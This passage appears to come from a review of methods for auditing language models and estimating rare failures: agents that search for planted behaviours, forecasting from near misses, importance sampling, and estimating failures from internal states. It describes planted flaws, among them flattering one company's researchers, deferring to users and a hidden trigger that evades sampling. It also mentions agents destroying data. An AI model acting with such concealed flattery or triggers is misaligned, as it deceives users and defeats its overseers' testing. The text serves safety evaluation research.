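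One of the behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, presumably because it seldom claimed to work there. When the target wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Sampling messages from the target helped because the condition was improbable for the agent but not for the target. This may not work for a flaw that arises naturally, because these targets had trained on material about the behaviour.

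Giving the agent results from a prepared audit can reduce its success rate. Petri, an automated auditing program, ran 106 standard scenarios on each target. When the agent could read summaries of the 50 most concerning transcripts, its success rate fell to 30.9%. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the summaries, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60. The standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and the agent spent much of its effort on ideas taken from them.

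### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

The success rate in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. A tester who estimated the number of natural failures from planted ones could therefore get answers that differ by more than a factor of two, with no way to know which was closer. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training leaves traces that may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training.

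In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in models for clinical use and found that the more readily a model put its bias into words, the more often an audit without access to its internals succeeded (a correlation of 0.79). A high recovery rate for planted flaws may therefore mean only that the flaws were conspicuous.

The size of a flaw also affects whether a search finds it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for one planted flaw in each of 24 prediction models, with three runs per model. It succeeded in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the same model, so repeating the search did not find the flaw it had missed. That flaw was the smallest of the planted reversals, in which the researchers had turned a factor's effect into its opposite. Because repeated runs always agreed,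 the researchers treated the results as 24 observations, not 72, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate.

Software engineers justify using planted faults to evaluate tests with the *coupling effect hypothesis*, which holds that tests able to catch small, simple faults will also catch most larger ones. But *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes the number of planted faults that tests miss as only an ordinal measure of the real defects that remain. This number can rank two sets of tests but can't show how many defects are left. Similarly, planted failures are more useful to a red team for comparing search methods than for counting the failures it hasn't found.

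Planted failures would be more informative about improbable failures if testers controlled how rare the planted ones were. A search of 10,000 tests will almost certainly hit a planted class with a total probability of 1 in 1,000, but has only a 1% chance of hitting one with a probability of 1 in a million. A recovery rate that combines the two mainly reflects how many of each the tester planted. Reporting a separate rate for each level of rarity would show how rare failures must be before the search begins to miss them.

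### Forecasting from near misses

A prompt that the target passes can still show how close the target is to failing. One that it would fail one time in 10,000 is much closer to producing a failure than one that it would fail one time in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance of failure the prompt's *elicitation probability*, *p*, and use it to forecast the target's behavior on many more prompts than they test.

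They first convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls in a nearly straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In terms of probabilities, the exponent shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, as in this invented example:

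| Number of prompts | Expected elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·⁷, or about 1 in 460 |

The exponent falls by a third at each step. A test of 1,000 prompts would have shown no failures, but its results still point to a risk of failure in a run of 100,000.

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, and the researchers measured how likely older Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores,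 had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the worst case 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

The method can also help a red team decide which proposer to use. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast whether many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would produce the worse failure. Their forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

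These forecasts extend a run by up to three orders of magnitude, but only for the same distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues say they did not study attackers who adapt. The method also works only if the rare failures belong to the same smooth tail as the near misses. Suppose the target always fails when a prompt contains a certain hidden trigger, and 1 prompt in 100,000 contains it. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none of these. The ten highest scores would then contain no evidence of the trigger, so the forecast could miss this failure even if it predicted ordinary ones very accurately.

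### A precise estimate that is far too low

A tester who wants the rate of a known failure can search for it deliberately and then correct for having done so. *Importance sampling* draws tests from a search distribution *s* that produces more failures, and weights each failure by how much more often *s* writes that test than the original distribution *q* does:

estimated failure mass = (1/*n*) × Σ *q*(x)/*s*(x), over all tests x that fail.

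If the search makes every test in a failure class 100,000 times as likely as before, each failure found counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. With 100 failures in 1,000 tests, the estimated probability of the class is one in a million. Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that any red-teaming method can serve as the search, provided the tester can calculate how much more or less likely it makes each test.

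When the search hardly ever reaches a class of failures, the estimate can be much too low while its apparent error stays small. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a system that fails when a normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low, and a search that has found only the high side.

For example, let the quantity have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the system fail above 4 or below −3. The search draws from a normal distribution centred on 4. With 10,000 tests, the results are typically:

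| | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 2% |
| Truth | 138 in 100,000 |

The estimate is 44 times too low, and a tester could not tell this from the data. Importance sampling is unbiased here because *s* gives every possible value some probability, but only about one run in 80 million would include a value below −3. That value's weight would be so large that the run's estimate would be around 100,000, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The average over all runs is correct only because it includes these rare runs, which a tester will almost certainly never see.

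A red team that concentrates on the one class of failure it has found is in the same position. Drawing some tests from the original distribution, *q*, is a partial safeguard. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tests came from *q*, there would be a 74% chance of at least one failure below −3, and its weight would be at most 10. But this only works for failures common enough to appear in 1,000 draws from *q*.

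Arief and colleagues address this by learning a region that contains all the failures and some harmless cases, so their result is an upper bound. This method relies on strong assumptions about the shape of the failure region, which suit some physical systems better than text. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that finding every important region can take too much computation to be practical when there are many dimensions.

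Recent work has made importance sampling practical for language models, but mostly for a different distribution, the target's possible replies to a fixed prompt. It estimates how often those replies are bad. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples from a version of the target steered towards unsafe answers, then reweights the results. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead change the target's weights step by step until the rare reply becomes common. Their training doesn't need an example of the failure, only a related signal that rises as the model gets closer to it.

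They tested this method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, in two models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were within about a factor of 16 of the true probability, averaged over the rarest events.

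That is a large improvement, but Yang and colleagues say that a tester can't confirm from the observed weights that the search has covered every path to the failure. Their signal can steer the model towards one group of bad replies and make others even less likely. For instance, a tester who used a signal based on one kind of delete command to estimate how often an agent destroys data would miss cases where the agent overwrites the files instead.

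### Estimating a failure without finding it

Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate, without a search, how often a model would choose a particular token as its next output. They used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and drew random inputs from simple distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens. They found the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

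The method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, records the model's internal state just before it produces an output in each of 65,536 runs. It splits each state into a part that points towards the rare output and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the rare output.

Suppose the rare output requires an unusual value in both parts, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the two are independent, they occur together once in 100 million runs, so 65,536 runs would almost certainly not include an example. But those runs would include six or seven unusual values of each part. Pairing every value of one part with every value of the other gives 4.3 billion artificial examples. About 43 of these contain both unusual values, which is the correct rate, so the tester can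 estimate the probability without seeing an input that causes the failure.

The assumption of independence is the weak point. In the original comparison, importance sampling, which has to find real examples, gave better estimates. However, many of its raw estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know.

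Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. The searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves through the space of internal states in stages towards the rare output, was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another. When they penalised underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition scored better because it erred on the high side. A red team might also prefer overestimates, since an estimate of zero for a real failure would be the most misleading result.

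Wu and Hilton give the example of a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into what looks like a random number. Finding an input that produces a given number is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that number is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. If a model's failures were hidden this well, no proposer would find them, whatever its prior, but a good enough account of the model's internal workings might still show that they exist.

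They suggest applying such an estimator to a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. The estimate would then not depend on what a proposer tends to write, though the tester would still need to specify the distribution and have access to the model's internals. Both studies used models of at most four layers and looked at a single output token, so the idea remains untested on the long conversations and sequences of actions that red teams care about.
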